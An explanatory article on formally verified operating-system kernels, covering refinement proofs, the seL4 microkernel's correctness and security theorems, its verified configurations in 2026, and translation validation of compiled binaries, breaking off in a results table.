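# Verified operating-system kernels: how far the proofs reach towards the processor, and how large the kernels are

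## What it means to prove a kernel correct

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among programs, carries data between them and devices such as disks, and stops each program from reading or overwriting the others. A verified kernel comes with a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that its code does what a written specification requires. Researchers began attempting such proofs in the 1970s, but finished them only for small, idealised kernels until 2009, when they verified seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines that now runs in commercial electric cars. In 2026 two researchers at MIT, working with AI agents, completed a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching.

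Processors run code in different modes. In user mode, a program can access only the memory that the kernel has made available to it. For anything more, such as a file or another block of memory, it must make a system call, a request that hands control to the kernel. The kernel must run in privileged mode, where these limits do not apply, because it fills in the tables that define them for the hardware.

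If a browser has a bug, the hardware still keeps the browser out of the mail program's memory. Nothing confines the kernel in this way, so in a kernel "every single bug can potentially cause arbitrary damage", as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) put it in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. For example, another program can steal passwords from even a flawless password manager if the kernel lets it read the manager's memory.

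Copy Fail, for example, was a logic error in a Linux cryptography module that affected most Linux distributions released since 2017. It was disclosed on 29 April 2026, and a working exploit appeared within 24 hours, according to UCLA's security notice *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026). The exploit reliably gave an ordinary user the powers of root, the account with complete control of the machine.

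### Monolithic kernels and microkernels

Linux is a monolithic kernel, which means that its file systems, network protocols and device drivers all run in privileged mode. On 1 November 2026 its source tree had 41,605,120 lines, of which 31,417,938 were code and the rest comments and blanks, according to a count in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). No computer runs all of it, because much of it is drivers for hardware the computer does not have, but every driver that does run has unrestricted access to the machine.

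A microkernel keeps only a few mechanisms in privileged mode, such as threads, message passing and control over memory. Drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs, which the kernel isolates from one another. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the seL4 microkernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. The Linux tree has nearly three thousand times as much.

In *The jury is in*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined critical Linux vulnerabilities and assessed the effect each would have had in a system built on a microkernel. They found that almost all would have dropped below critical severity, and that a verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% completely. Heiser is one of seL4's creators, and the figures depend on judging how attacks would have gone against a different design. But it is hard to dispute that a microkernel reduces the harm, because a bad driver that can reach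 only its own memory and its own device does less damage than one that can reach everything.

Keeping a kernel small makes it feasible to prove it correct, but does not by itself eliminate bugs. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would leave ten to thirty in a kernel of 10,000 lines, and he points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems based on microkernels.

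### From the specification down to the circuits

An event in a computer, such as the kernel marking page 2 of memory as taken, can be described at several levels of detail. A page is a block of fixed size, usually four kilobytes.

| Level | What it consists of | The event at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | Statements in mathematical logic of what the kernel must do | Page 2 leaves the set of free pages |
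| Source code | The text that programmers write, mostly in C | `b = b & ~(1 << 2);` |
| Binary | The bytes that a compiler makes from the source | A handful of instructions, a few bytes each |
| Instruction set architecture (ISA) | The definition of what each instruction does | The rule that `and` combines two registers bit by bit |
| Circuits | The logic gates of an actual processor | A row of AND gates, one for each bit |

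Errors can arise between any two neighbouring rows. The programmer may misread the specification, the compiler may mistranslate the C, and the processor may not behave as its manual describes. A proof cannot cover the intentions of the people who wanted the kernel, which lie above the top row, or the physics below the bottom row. It cannot cover C source text directly either, as Klein points out in *Operating System Verification*, because someone must first translate the text into logic using a formal account of what each C construct means. Projects make this translation at different levels, starting from C, assembly code, the binary or a description of the circuits. "Each proof has to stop somewhere," Klein wrote in *Correct OS kernel?* about his own team's choice.

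The meaning of "verified" depends on which two levels the proof connects. The seL4 proof of 2009 connected a specification to C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. The xv6 proof starts from the bytes of the binary and a formal model of the RISC-V instruction set, so it does not need that assumption. A few much smaller systems have proofs that extend down to the circuits.

A vendor could truthfully call a kernel verified after proving any of several properties, so the reader also has to know which one was proved. Functional correctness, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the code, is a demanding one. A less demanding proof might show only that the kernel never accesses memory outside its bounds, or only that it keeps the data of different programs apart.

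### Refinement, worked on four pages of memory

The standard way to connect two descriptions of a system is refinement, a relation in which the more detailed description allows no behaviour that the more abstract one forbids. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved refinement in *seL4* by forward simulation.

Treat each level as a machine that moves from state to state. Write *a* for a state of the specification and *c* for a state of the code, and let R be a relation that holds between *a* and *c* when they represent the same situation. Forward simulation then makes two demands:

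1. Every starting state of the code is related by R to some starting state of the specification.
2. Whenever R(*a*, *c*) holds and the code can step from *c* to *c′*, the specification allows a step from *a* to some *a′* such that R(*a′*, *c′*) holds.

The matching steps must also agree on anything a program can see, such as the value a system call returns. Otherwise one could choose an R that relates every state of the code to every state of the specification, and the proof would show very little. Starting from the first requirement and applying the second repeatedly shows that every run of the code, however long, has a matching run of the specification.

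Now take a kernel with four pages of memory, numbered 0 to 3, and one operation, `alloc`, which hands out a free page. In the specification the state is a set F of free pages. If F is not empty, `alloc` returns any page *p* in F, and the new state is F without *p*. If F is empty, `alloc` returns −1 and F stays as it was. In the code the state is a bitmap `b` with one bit per page, where 1 means free:

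```c
int alloc(void) {
  for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
    if (b & (1 << i)) {       /* is page i free? */
      b = b & ~(1 << i);      /* mark it as taken */
      return i;
    }
  return -1;
}
```

The relation R(F, `b`) holds when, for every page *i*, *i* is in F exactly if bit *i* of `b` is 1. At the start, all four pages are free and all four bits are 1, which meets the first demand.

Suppose pages 1 and 2 are free. Then F = {1, 2}, and the bitmap, written with page 0 on the left, is 0110. The code skips page 0, finds page 1 free, clears its bit and returns 1, which leaves the bitmap as 0010. The specification allows two steps from {1, 2}, either returning 1 and leaving {2} or returning 2 and leaving {1}. The first step matches the code's because both return 1 and R({2}, 0010) holds.

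A proof has to cover every case, not just this one. If the code returns page *i*, bit *i* was 1, so by R page *i* was in F and the specification allows this result. The code clears bit *i* and changes no other bit, so R holds again afterwards. If the code returns −1, every bit was 0, so F was empty and the specification requires −1. With four pages, one could instead test all sixteen bitmaps. But a machine with four gigabytes of memory has about a million pages, and the argument is no longer for its 2 to the power of a million bitmaps than for the sixteen.

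If the line that marks the page as taken is deleted, the code still returns 1 from 0110. That is a legitimate answer, so a test that made one call and checked the result would pass. But the bitmap is still 0110, while the specification can only move to {2} when the result is 1. R({2}, 0110) is false, because bit 1 is 1 but page 1 is not in the set. There is no other *a′* to choose, so the proof cannot be completed. The person writing it is left to prove a false statement about bit 1, and that statement fairly describes the bug. On a real machine, the next call would give page 1 to a second program, and the two programs would read and overwrite each other's data.

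Unlike the example, real kernels store some information twice for speed. A kernel might keep a counter of free pages next to the bitmap, so that `alloc` can refuse at once when the counter is zero. The proof then needs an invariant, a statement that holds at every agreed point. Here the invariant is that the counter equals the number of 1 bits, and every operation that changes either one must preserve it. About 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved for seL4 concerned preserving invariants. The example also treats a whole call as one step, which is valid only if nothing else can access the bitmap during the call. Two processor cores running `alloc` at the same time could both read bit 1 as set before either had cleared it.

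The specification leaves the choice of page open, and the code always takes the lowest. Specifications leave such choices open on purpose. The abstract specification of seL4, for example, let the scheduler pick any thread that was ready to run and left the actual policy to the lower layers. But an allocator that chose between pages 1 and 2 according to one bit of another program's secret key would also satisfy the specification, and it would leak the bit. If a property holds of each individual run of the specification, for instance that `alloc` never hands out a page that is already taken, refinement guarantees that it holds of each run of the code too. Non-interference, the property that one program can learn nothing about another except through permitted channels, is defined by comparing different runs, so it needs a separate proof.

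### Safety and liveness

The second demand applies only "whenever the code can step". Code that never finishes a call never completes a step, so there is nothing to match, and an `alloc` that loops forever satisfies the demand. Forward simulation in this plain form establishes a safety property, meaning that nothing forbidden happens. A liveness property means that something required eventually happens, such as a call returning or a waiting program getting its turn.

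Kernel proofs differ in whether they show that the kernel makes progress. Klein and colleagues proved separately that every seL4 system call terminates. The xv6 theorem is purely a safety property. As Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) explain in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, it specifies which outputs are legal but does not require the system to produce any. The evidence that xv6 prints something comes from running it.

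### Who checks the proof, and who checks the theorem

Nobody could check proofs of this size by eye. The xv6 proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, most of them tedious, and people miss errors in tedious work. Researchers therefore write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a theorem's proof against the rules of logic. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, and the xv6 proof uses Rocq, formerly known as Coq. A proof assistant may itself have a bug, but the part that has to be correct can be small. Isabelle can write out its proofs in a form that a short, independent program can check again.

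A proof assistant can check almost any mathematical argument, but a person or an AI agent has to supply it. An SMT solver handles a narrower range of problems without that help. It takes a logical formula about numbers, bits and arrays and determines whether any values satisfy it. One could ask it for a bitmap `b` and a free page *i* such that, after the line that marks the page as taken, bit *i* is still 1 or some other bit has changed. The solver would report that no such values exist, which proves the line correct for every bitmap and free page. If the line were deleted, it would return a counterexample such as 0110 and page 1. Solvers work well on such narrow questions, and Klein and colleagues used them to match seL4's binary against its C code. As they acknowledge, the result is then not strictly a theorem inside Isabelle/HOL, and one has to trust the solvers too.

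The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold on the real machine. The term comes from the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers. For xv6, the TCB includes the Rocq checker and the formal model of the RISC-V computer, with its memory and devices. For seL4 in 2014, it included the hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. In both cases, the proof removes the kernel's C code from the TCB.

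The proof text is also outside the TCB. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem follows, however inelegant the proof is and whoever or whatever wrote it. Klein made this point years before AI agents could write proofs, explaining that checking a proof takes only the formal specifications and the proof itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect their proof, most of which was written by AI agents.

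No program can check whether the theorem states what people wanted. The allocator's specification, for example, leaves out what the pages contain. If a program could store its passwords in page 1 and then give the page back, code that passed page 1 to the next program with the passwords still in it would refine the specification. Klein and colleagues concede to an imagined cynic that a verified kernel has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that a specification is shorter than the code and works with simpler concepts, so its mistakes are easier to find, and that whole classes of error, such as stray pointers, cannot occur in it. That is a good answer provided somebody reads the specification. A careful reader of the xv6 theorem will find that it specifies what may appear on the console after certain commands, but does not guarantee that one process cannot spy on another.

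## From specification to C code: the seL4 proof

The builders of seL4 wanted a kernel fast enough for real products and simple enough to prove correct. These aims conflict because kernel developers get speed by working up from the details of the hardware, whereas people who write proofs prefer to start from a simple model that leaves those details out. The team resolved much of the conflict in the design by keeping whatever is hardest to reason about out of the kernel.

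### A kernel designed for proof

A program on seL4 can act on a thread, a page of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a token that identifies one object and gives the holder certain rights over it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, because the kernel keeps them in memory that only it can write. The version that Klein and colleagues describe has six system calls, and all of them require a capability except the one that gives up the processor.

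seL4 has no heap, the common pool from which most kernels take memory for their own records and which can run out. Heiser explains that when the machine starts, the kernel hands capabilities for all free memory to the first user program, and after that it gets memory only when a program gives it some. To create a thread, for example, a program asks the kernel to "retype" a piece of its free memory as a thread control block, the kernel's record of a thread. The proof must show that the new object lies inside that piece and overlaps nothing else. It need not show that memory is shared out sensibly, because user programs decide how to do that.

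The four-page allocator was easy to reason about because nothing else could access its bitmap during a call. seL4's designers put effort into getting the same property in a real kernel. The verified kernel runs on a single core and contains only one device driver, for the timer, which it sets up once.

Interrupts are signals that devices send when they need service. If one could arrive between any two instructions, the proof would have to show that every interrupt handler preserved whatever the interrupted code relied on. seL4 therefore keeps interrupts off while it is running. This does little harm because most calls are short. During the few long ones, such as destroying a large object, the kernel checks at chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it records its progress in the object or in the last capability to it, leaves the call and handles the interrupt. It later restarts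 the call, repeating all the call's checks. The kernel's data are consistent at each of these points, so the proof can treat the interruption as the end of one call and the start of another.

Most calls also have two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything. It then performs the operation, which cannot fail at that point, so there is never a half-finished change to undo.

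### Two specifications and a C program

Klein and colleagues connected the specification to the C code in two steps, with a second specification in between.

The abstract specification describes the effect of each system call using sets, lists, trees and functions. It leaves out the algorithms and data structures but specifies exactly everything a program can observe, down to the position of each argument in the processor's registers. It represents numbers as 32-bit words because a program can run into their limits.

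The executable specification fills in how the kernel does its work. For example, the abstract specification uses a tree to record which capability came from which, while the executable one uses a doubly linked list and updates its links one by one. It still omits how C packs this data into bytes. The developers wrote it as a program in Haskell, a functional programming language, and connected it to a hardware simulator so that they could run real user programs on the design early. A tool then translated the Haskell into Isabelle/HOL. A mistake in that translation could not undermine the final theorem, because the theorem relates the C code to the abstract specification and does not refer to the executable one.

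The team could not ship the Haskell version because Haskell programs need a runtime system, which is much larger than seL4 itself and pauses the program at inconvenient times to reclaim unused memory. The team therefore rewrote the kernel by hand in C.

To reason about the C code, the team first had to define in logic what C programs do. Their definition treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes, with no types attached. It also specifies how integers and structures are laid out in bytes and what happens when the code converts one type of pointer to another. Reasoning only about bytes would be tedious, since even showing that a change to one thread's priority leaves another thread alone would require a proof that two ranges of addresses do not overlap. So the team proved rules that let them reason about whole objects wherever the code respects its types. For every access through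 a pointer, their tool also requires a proof that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned.

In return, the kernel's programmers had to write C without taking the address of a local variable, calling a function through a pointer, or using `goto`. The first restriction was the most inconvenient, because C programmers commonly pass such addresses to functions to get large results back. It lets the proof assume that no write through a pointer changes a local variable.

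By the two refinement theorems, the executable specification refines the abstract one and the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Between kernel calls, the model lets user programs change the memory they can access in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as broken ones. In Isabelle, "sorry" marks a statement that is assumed but not yet proved. The team removed the last "sorry" from the proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

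Later the team verified the fast path, a hand-optimised route through the kernel for short messages, by proving that it has the same effect as the ordinary route. Its two C functions have only 287 lines, but they do things in a different order from the ordinary code, and much of the difficulty was in showing that this doesn't change the result.

### One system call at every level

Suppose thread A holds a capability for the control block of thread B and uses it to lower B's priority from 100 to 50. A puts its request in the processor's registers and executes the instruction that enters the kernel. In all three descriptions of the kernel, it first decodes the request and checks A's authority. If the check fails, A gets an error code, which must be the same in all three descriptions because A can see it.

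After a successful check, they differ considerably. The original abstract specification leaves scheduling open, so B's priority does not affect which thread may run next. Even the idle thread, which does nothing, is always permitted.

In the executable specification, the kernel has a queue of threads for each priority. It searches from the highest priority downwards and runs the first ready thread it finds. A waiting thread may stay in its queue until a search finds and removes it. Lowering a thread's priority from 100 to 50 means moving it from queue 100 to queue 50.

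The C function does the same with pointers. Simplified, it looks like this:

```c
if (t->queued) {
  remove(t, queue[t->priority]);
  if (ready(t))
    insert(t, queue[new_priority]);
  else
    t->queued = false;
}
t->priority = new_priority;
```

In the C code, each queue is a chain of pointers through the control blocks, and `queued` is a single bit in a packed word. The relation R between the executable specification and the C code holds when the chain for each priority contains exactly the threads in the specification's list for that priority, in the same order. The proof assumes that R holds at the start and shows that it holds at the end. It must also show that every pointer is valid and that both priorities fall within the array.

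If the last line came first, the code would try to remove B from queue 50 while B was still in queue 100. This would do no harm if B were in the middle of its queue, because removing it from there changes only its neighbours in the doubly linked list. But if B were first in queue 100, the code would overwrite the start of queue 50 and lose the threads waiting there. R would no longer hold, so nobody could finish the proof.

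The example also shows that the headline theorem does not by itself guarantee that the kernel respects priorities, because the original abstract specification allows a kernel to choose the idle thread every time. Only the step from the executable specification to C gives that guarantee.

### Why invariants took so much work

The priority code works only if the queues are well formed when it starts. For instance, every forward link must have a matching back link, and every element must be a thread control block. Functions that have nothing to do with scheduling must preserve these properties too, because a stray write through any pointer could break a link. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants across the levels. In the first refinement step, comparing the two specifications took at most a fifth of the effort, and proving invariants took most of the rest.

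A safer language than C would partly guarantee some invariants, such as that no two objects overlap. The hard ones justify shortcuts in the kernel. For example, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must ensure that nothing still points into it. Searching the whole machine for pointers would take far too long, so the kernel instead checks whether any other capability descends from the capability for the block, which takes one pointer comparison.

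The proof that this is enough goes roughly as follows. If an object in the block still refers to other objects, there is a capability for it. Every capability for an object in the block descends from the capability for the block itself. So if that capability has no descendants, no object in the block refers to anything. In seL4, if *x* refers to *y*, there is also a route from *y* back to *x*. An object that refers to nothing therefore has nothing referring to it, and the kernel can safely reuse its memory. These facts are invariants, and the team had to show that every kernel operation, including deletion, preserves them.

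### What functional correctness rules out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* lists common errors that cannot occur in a verified configuration if the proof's assumptions hold. The kernel cannot overflow a buffer, follow a null pointer, use a pointer to the wrong type of data, leak memory, crash or loop forever, and no program can subvert it with malformed arguments. The team did not have to check for these errors one at a time, because its version of forward simulation requires that the code does not fail at any step. Failure includes any operation that the team's definition of C leaves undefined.

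The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* describes a bug that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm, even in verified configurations, when it performed cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The proof did not rule out this bug because it assumes that cache operations are correct. The Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects since 2009 in the code that the proof covers. The Foundation is not a neutral source, but it freely reports defects in the unverified configurations.

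Functional correctness does not limit how long a call takes or make the programs on top of the kernel correct. A verified kernel will still deliver a buggy controller's instruction to release the brakes. A reader also cannot tell from the abstract specification alone whether one program can access another's memory, because that depends on which capabilities the programs have and which they might acquire later. Klein and colleagues therefore proved further theorems about the specification.

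### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

A car might have a brake controller and a network driver that an attacker could take over. The driver should be able to send messages to the controller but do nothing else to it. Each has too many capabilities for anyone to inspect, so the team's access-control model groups them under a few labels, here "driver", "controller" and "channel". The labels, and arrows showing what each may do to the others, form a policy. A kernel state conforms to the policy if no component has more authority than the arrows allow.

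The first theorem, authority confinement, states that if the kernel conforms to the policy before a call, it still conforms afterwards. This cannot hold for every policy, because if the policy let the controller pass its capabilities to the driver, the driver's authority could grow. The theorem therefore requires that the policy lets no label grant capabilities to another, and that the running program does not control a program with a different label. Some trusted programs need these powers. The theorem does not cover their calls, so someone has to verify separately that these programs do not abuse their powers.

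Integrity means that a call changes only what the policy lets the caller change. If the driver sends a message, the kernel may wake a controller that was waiting for it. The controller's private memory doesn't change, whatever code the attacker runs in the driver. Since the kernel still conforms to the policy after the call, the same argument applies to every later call.

The team proved both theorems for the abstract specification in about seven person-months. It then used the refinement theorem to prove them for the C code, which was possible because both theorems concern one step of one run.

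Confidentiality is harder, because reading data doesn't change it. To tell whether the driver has learned something about the controller's secret key, one has to compare two runs that differ only in the key. Klein and colleagues formulated this roughly as follows. Let P be the part of the system that might be learning something, and Q the part that is running now. Take any two states that look the same to P and, if the policy allows information to flow from Q to P, also to Q. After one step from each, the two new states must still look the same to P.

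The open choices in seL4's abstract specification could hide leaks, just as the allocator's free choice of page could. The team therefore wrote a second version of the specification, replacing every open choice visible to programs with the choice the kernel makes. Confidentiality proved for that version carries over to the C code.

They also had to change the kernel's scheduler. If a busy controller could delay the driver, the driver could learn from the delay that the controller was busy. The new scheduler gives each part of the system, or domain, a fixed turn, and priorities matter only within a domain. The theorem protects domains from one another, but not threads within the same domain. The 2014 proof also required all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so drivers had to check their devices repeatedly for events, and it required that no domain be able to destroy something it shared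 with another. The theorem still does not rule out timing leaks, because the model has no clock finer than the scheduler's ticks.

These restrictions are severe, and some make ordinary systems awkward to build. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, relaxed one of them in June. Developers previously had to compile a single fixed timetable into the kernel. They can now load several timetables and switch between them, for example to give virtual machines longer turns while they start up. Proofcraft proved the new mechanism correct, and it is part of seL4 15.0.0.

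Availability means that one program cannot deprive another of its resources. Klein and colleagues derive it from the other two properties: if the driver can neither change the controller's resources nor exchange information with it, it cannot take those resources away. The kernel also uses only memory that the caller supplies, so the driver can exhaust only its own supply. Processor time needs a separate analysis of how long each call can take. Heiser reports that the original analysis applied to Arm processors that are now mostly obsolete, and that his group has recently redone it for 64-bit RISC-V.

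All the security theorems assume that the system starts in a state that conforms to the policy. The team wrote a program that sets up the initial capabilities from a written description, and proved that the program's design either produces the described configuration or halts. In 2014 they had not yet proved that the program's C code followed the design.

### Which versions had which proofs in late 2026

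The name seL4 covers many combinations of processor and features, and each needs its own proof. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* gives the position before the summer of 2026, and Proofcraft has since announced two advances. Together they put the C-level proofs here:

| Configuration, on one core | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
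| 32-bit Arm, able to host virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, able to host virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | In progress | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | No | No |

None of these proofs covers the code that starts the kernel, or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach.

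The mixed-criticality configuration is for machines that run vital and less important tasks on the same processor. It lets a system designer give each task a budget of processor time. An Ethernet driver might get two microseconds in every ten, so that it can interrupt a control loop without starving it. In March 2026 Heiser expected the configuration to be verified in 2027. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June, and was still porting it to 64-bit Arm in the autumn. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 list several bugs found through these proofs. The June result does not include the security theorems, so a manufacturer using RISC-V must still choose between a kernel with verified time budgets and one with a proof of confidentiality.

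The August result, which is broader, completes the security proofs for the C code on 64-bit Arm in a configuration that can host virtual machines. Supporting virtual machines made the proof harder. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that the state of a virtual processor, like that of the floating-point unit, may stay in physical registers when the kernel switches to another thread. If the kernel mishandled this state, the next program could read what the previous one left there.

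seL4 also runs on several cores, but without a proof. The existing multicore version lets only one core at a time into most of the kernel, and Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the same abstracts that the locking can add around 50% to the cost of critical operations. The alternative is a multikernel, with a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The copies need no locks inside the kernel, and each remains close to the single-core program that the team has already verified. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a fixed arrangement of this kind, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

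## From C code to processor instructions

The seL4 proofs described so far stop at C and assume that the compiler, gcc, translates it correctly. But gcc is much larger than seL4, and nobody has verified it. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) sets out to remove this assumption. It cites a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers.

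### How C and the binary can disagree

Even a compiler without bugs can produce a binary that differs from what the proof assumes, because the C standard leaves some decisions to the compiler, such as how many bytes to use for an enumeration (a type made up of named constants). The tool that translates seL4's C into logic treated enumerations as 32 bits wide, but gcc on Arm uses the shortest type that fits. As a result, some fields in the kernel's data had different sizes in the logic and the binary. Sewell and colleagues fixed this by changing the source to use 32-bit integers explicitly.

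For other operations, the standard sets no requirements, and the compiler may produce any instructions. In his thesis, *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems*, Sewell (2017) reports such an operation in seL4's unverified boot code. The expression `0xf << 28` shifts a 1 into the sign bit of a signed integer, which the standard forbids. The function containing this expression always performed the shift, so any binary would have counted as a correct translation of the function. Sewell fixed it by writing `0xful << 28`, which makes the number unsigned.

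### Three ways to reach the binary

One solution is a verified compiler, whose developers prove once that, for every program it accepts, the binary does only what the source allows. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq. The study of compiler defects gives some evidence that this works. It found five bugs in CompCert, all in parts the proof did not cover, and CompCert was the only compiler whose code generation the testers failed to break.

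The seL4 team compiled the kernel with CompCert, after some changes by hand, but could not join the two proofs together. CompCert's theorem is about CompCert's own definition of C, which is stricter than seL4's. In a 2013 talk, Sewell and colleagues illustrate the difference with this expression:

```c
(pt_t *)(pt[x] & 0xFFFFF000)
```

Kernels need to take a number from a page table, clear its lowest 12 bits and treat the result as a pointer, because page tables contain addresses as plain numbers. But on a strict reading of the C standard, a program may get pointers only by taking the address of an object, asking the memory allocator for one, or moving within an object. seL4's definition of C, in which memory is just bytes, allows the conversion. CompCert's definition treats pointers and memory more abstractly.

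The seL4 and CompCert proofs also use different proof assistants, whose logics are not directly compatible. Because of how seL4's definition of C is built, the team would have had to prove it equivalent to CompCert's for seL4's code specifically, rather than once for all programs. It would make as much sense to compare the C code directly with the binary. The builders of CertiKOS, another verified kernel, avoided the problem by writing their proofs for CompCert's version of C.

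Another solution is to prove the binary correct directly, as William Bevier did in 1989 for KIT, an operating system of a few hundred lines of assembly code. Such a proof doesn't depend on the compiler or the C standard, but it lacks the variable names, types and loops that make source code comprehensible. Sewell and colleagues call manual reasoning about a detailed model of Arm "hopelessly tedious". The xv6 proof also works directly on the binary, but AI agents do most of the tedious work.

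The seL4 team chose translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues had proposed in 1998. The compiler stays as it is, and after each compilation a separate tool tries to prove that the binary matches the source. If the tool fails, the compiled code may be wrong, or it may be correct but the tool could not find the proof.

### Bringing the two programs into one language

For the C side of their proof, Sewell and colleagues used the same logical model of the C code as the 2009 proof. The final argument does not rely on the C text, so they no longer had to trust the tool that translated it into the model. If that tool mistranslated a line of C and gcc compiled it correctly, the model would not match the binary and the new proof would fail. If both made the same mistake, the binary would still match the model, which the 2009 proof shows meets the specification.

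On the binary side, they used the Cambridge Arm model, a formal definition of the Arm instruction set that Anthony Fox wrote for the HOL4 proof assistant. Fox began it for a proof about the ARM6, an old processor, and later extended it to cover every instruction in versions 4 to 7 of the architecture. No proof connects the extended model to modern chips, but Fox and Myreen tested it extensively against real ones.

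The model is too detailed to use directly, so Myreen's decompiler reads the bytes of the binary and uses the model to prove a small theorem about each instruction. For an instruction that adds r1 to r3, it proves that if r3 contains *x* and r1 contains *y*, then afterwards r3 contains *x* + *y*, truncated to 32 bits, and the program counter has advanced by four bytes. The decompiler then combines these theorems into one theorem about a whole function.

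The stack, a region of memory that a compiler uses for values that do not fit in registers, complicated decompilation. On Arm, for instance, a function with eight arguments receives four in registers and four on the stack, so the binary reads memory where the C code only uses variables. The first decompiler worked out which instructions accessed the stack and turned those accesses back into variables. This was feasible because seL4's code never takes the address of a local variable, but it still failed in some cases, such as arrays on the stack. The later version, described in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018), treats the stack as a second memory and leaves the proof that the two memories stay separate to the next stage.

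Both programs then become graphs. A node in a graph computes a value, chooses between two branches or calls a function, and the arrows show which node comes next. All values are machine words, so a pointer is a 32-bit number and a field of a structure is an address plus an offset. The C graph has a special exit called Err. For instance, before the code follows a pointer, a node checks whether the pointer is null and leads to Err if it is.

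The validation may assume that the C program never reaches Err, because the 2009 proof had already shown that every such check succeeds. A compiler may assume that a program obeys the rules of C, and the 2009 proof shows that seL4 obeys the rules these checks express.

### A loop and its compiled form

The tool compares one pair of functions at a time. If a function has no loops, there are only finitely many paths through it, and an SMT solver can check directly that equal inputs give equal outputs. A loop could run any number of times, so it needs an induction. This function adds up 100 numbers stored from address `p` onwards:

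```c
unsigned total(unsigned *p) {
  unsigned s = 0;
  for (unsigned i = 0; i < 100; i++)
    s = s + p[i];
  return s;
}
```

A compiler could turn it into these Arm instructions:

```
total: add  r2, r0, #400    ; r2 = address just past the last number
       mov  r3, #0          ; s = 0
head:  ldr  r1, [r0], #4    ; load a number, then add 4 to r0
       add  r3, r3, r1      ; add it to the sum
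       cmp  r0, r2          ; reached the end?
       bne  head            ; if not, go round again
       mov  r0, r3          ; put the sum where the caller expects it
       bx   lr              ; return
```

The counter `i` has disappeared. Instead, r0 starts as `p` and moves through the array four bytes at a time until it reaches r2. The test has moved from the top of the loop to the bottom, which is safe because the first test, 0 < 100, always succeeds.

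The tool matches the loops by picking a point in each and a relation between the variables at those points. Here the points are the start of the loop body in C and `head` in the binary. The relation is that `r0 = p + 4i`, `r2 = p + 400`, `r3 = s`, and both programs have the same memory. The relation holds at the first visit because `i` and `s` are 0, `r0` is `p` and `r3` is 0.

For the induction step, the tool asks the solver for a counterexample. It wants values for which the relation holds now and the binary goes round again, but the C program either stops or comes back with values that no longer match. Writing m[a] for the word at address a, the query is roughly:

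```
r0 = p + 4*i  and  r2 = p + 400  and  r3 = s  and  i < 100
and  r0 + 4 != r2
and  not ( i + 1 < 100
           and  r0 + 4 = p + 4*(i + 1)
           and  r3 + m[r0] = s + m[p + 4*i] )
```

No such values exist, so the relation holds at every visit. The query also needs the condition i < 100, which is not part of the relation. Without it, the solver could return i = 150, where the C program would stop but the binary would continue because it had already passed its end address. Sewell explains that the tool usually gets this kind of fact automatically, because its induction normally covers two successive visits to the loop, and the C program must have passed its own test to get from one to the other.

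One more query checks the end of the loop. When r0 + 4 equals r2, the binary stops, and the C program must stop too, with the same sum. If a compiler bug had put 396 instead of 400 in the first instruction, the solver would return the counterexample i = 98, where the binary stops one number too early.

The tool has to find the points and the relation itself, since gcc's output includes no hints about them. In 2013 it mostly tried one candidate after another. For 33 of seL4's 43 loops, the first candidate that held for the first few visits also passed the induction, while the worst loop took 84 attempts. By 2017 Sewell had sped up the search with the solver's counterexamples, each of which usually rules out many candidates.

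Compilers also change how many times a loop iterates. If a loop always runs four times, gcc may write out its body four times and drop the loop. The tool then uses the solver to check whether the C loop could start a fifth iteration. If it can't, the tool also treats the C loop as four copies of its body. At higher optimisation levels, gcc may compile a loop so that each pass in the binary does the work of two C iterations. The 2017 version handles this by matching successive passes in the binary with every second iteration in C.

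### The 2013 experiment and its sequel

Sewell and colleagues applied the method to about 9,500 lines of C, compiled for Arm by an unmodified gcc 4.5.1. They tried both moderate optimisation (-O1) and the usual setting for fast code (-O2).

| | -O1 | -O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
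| Not attempted | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

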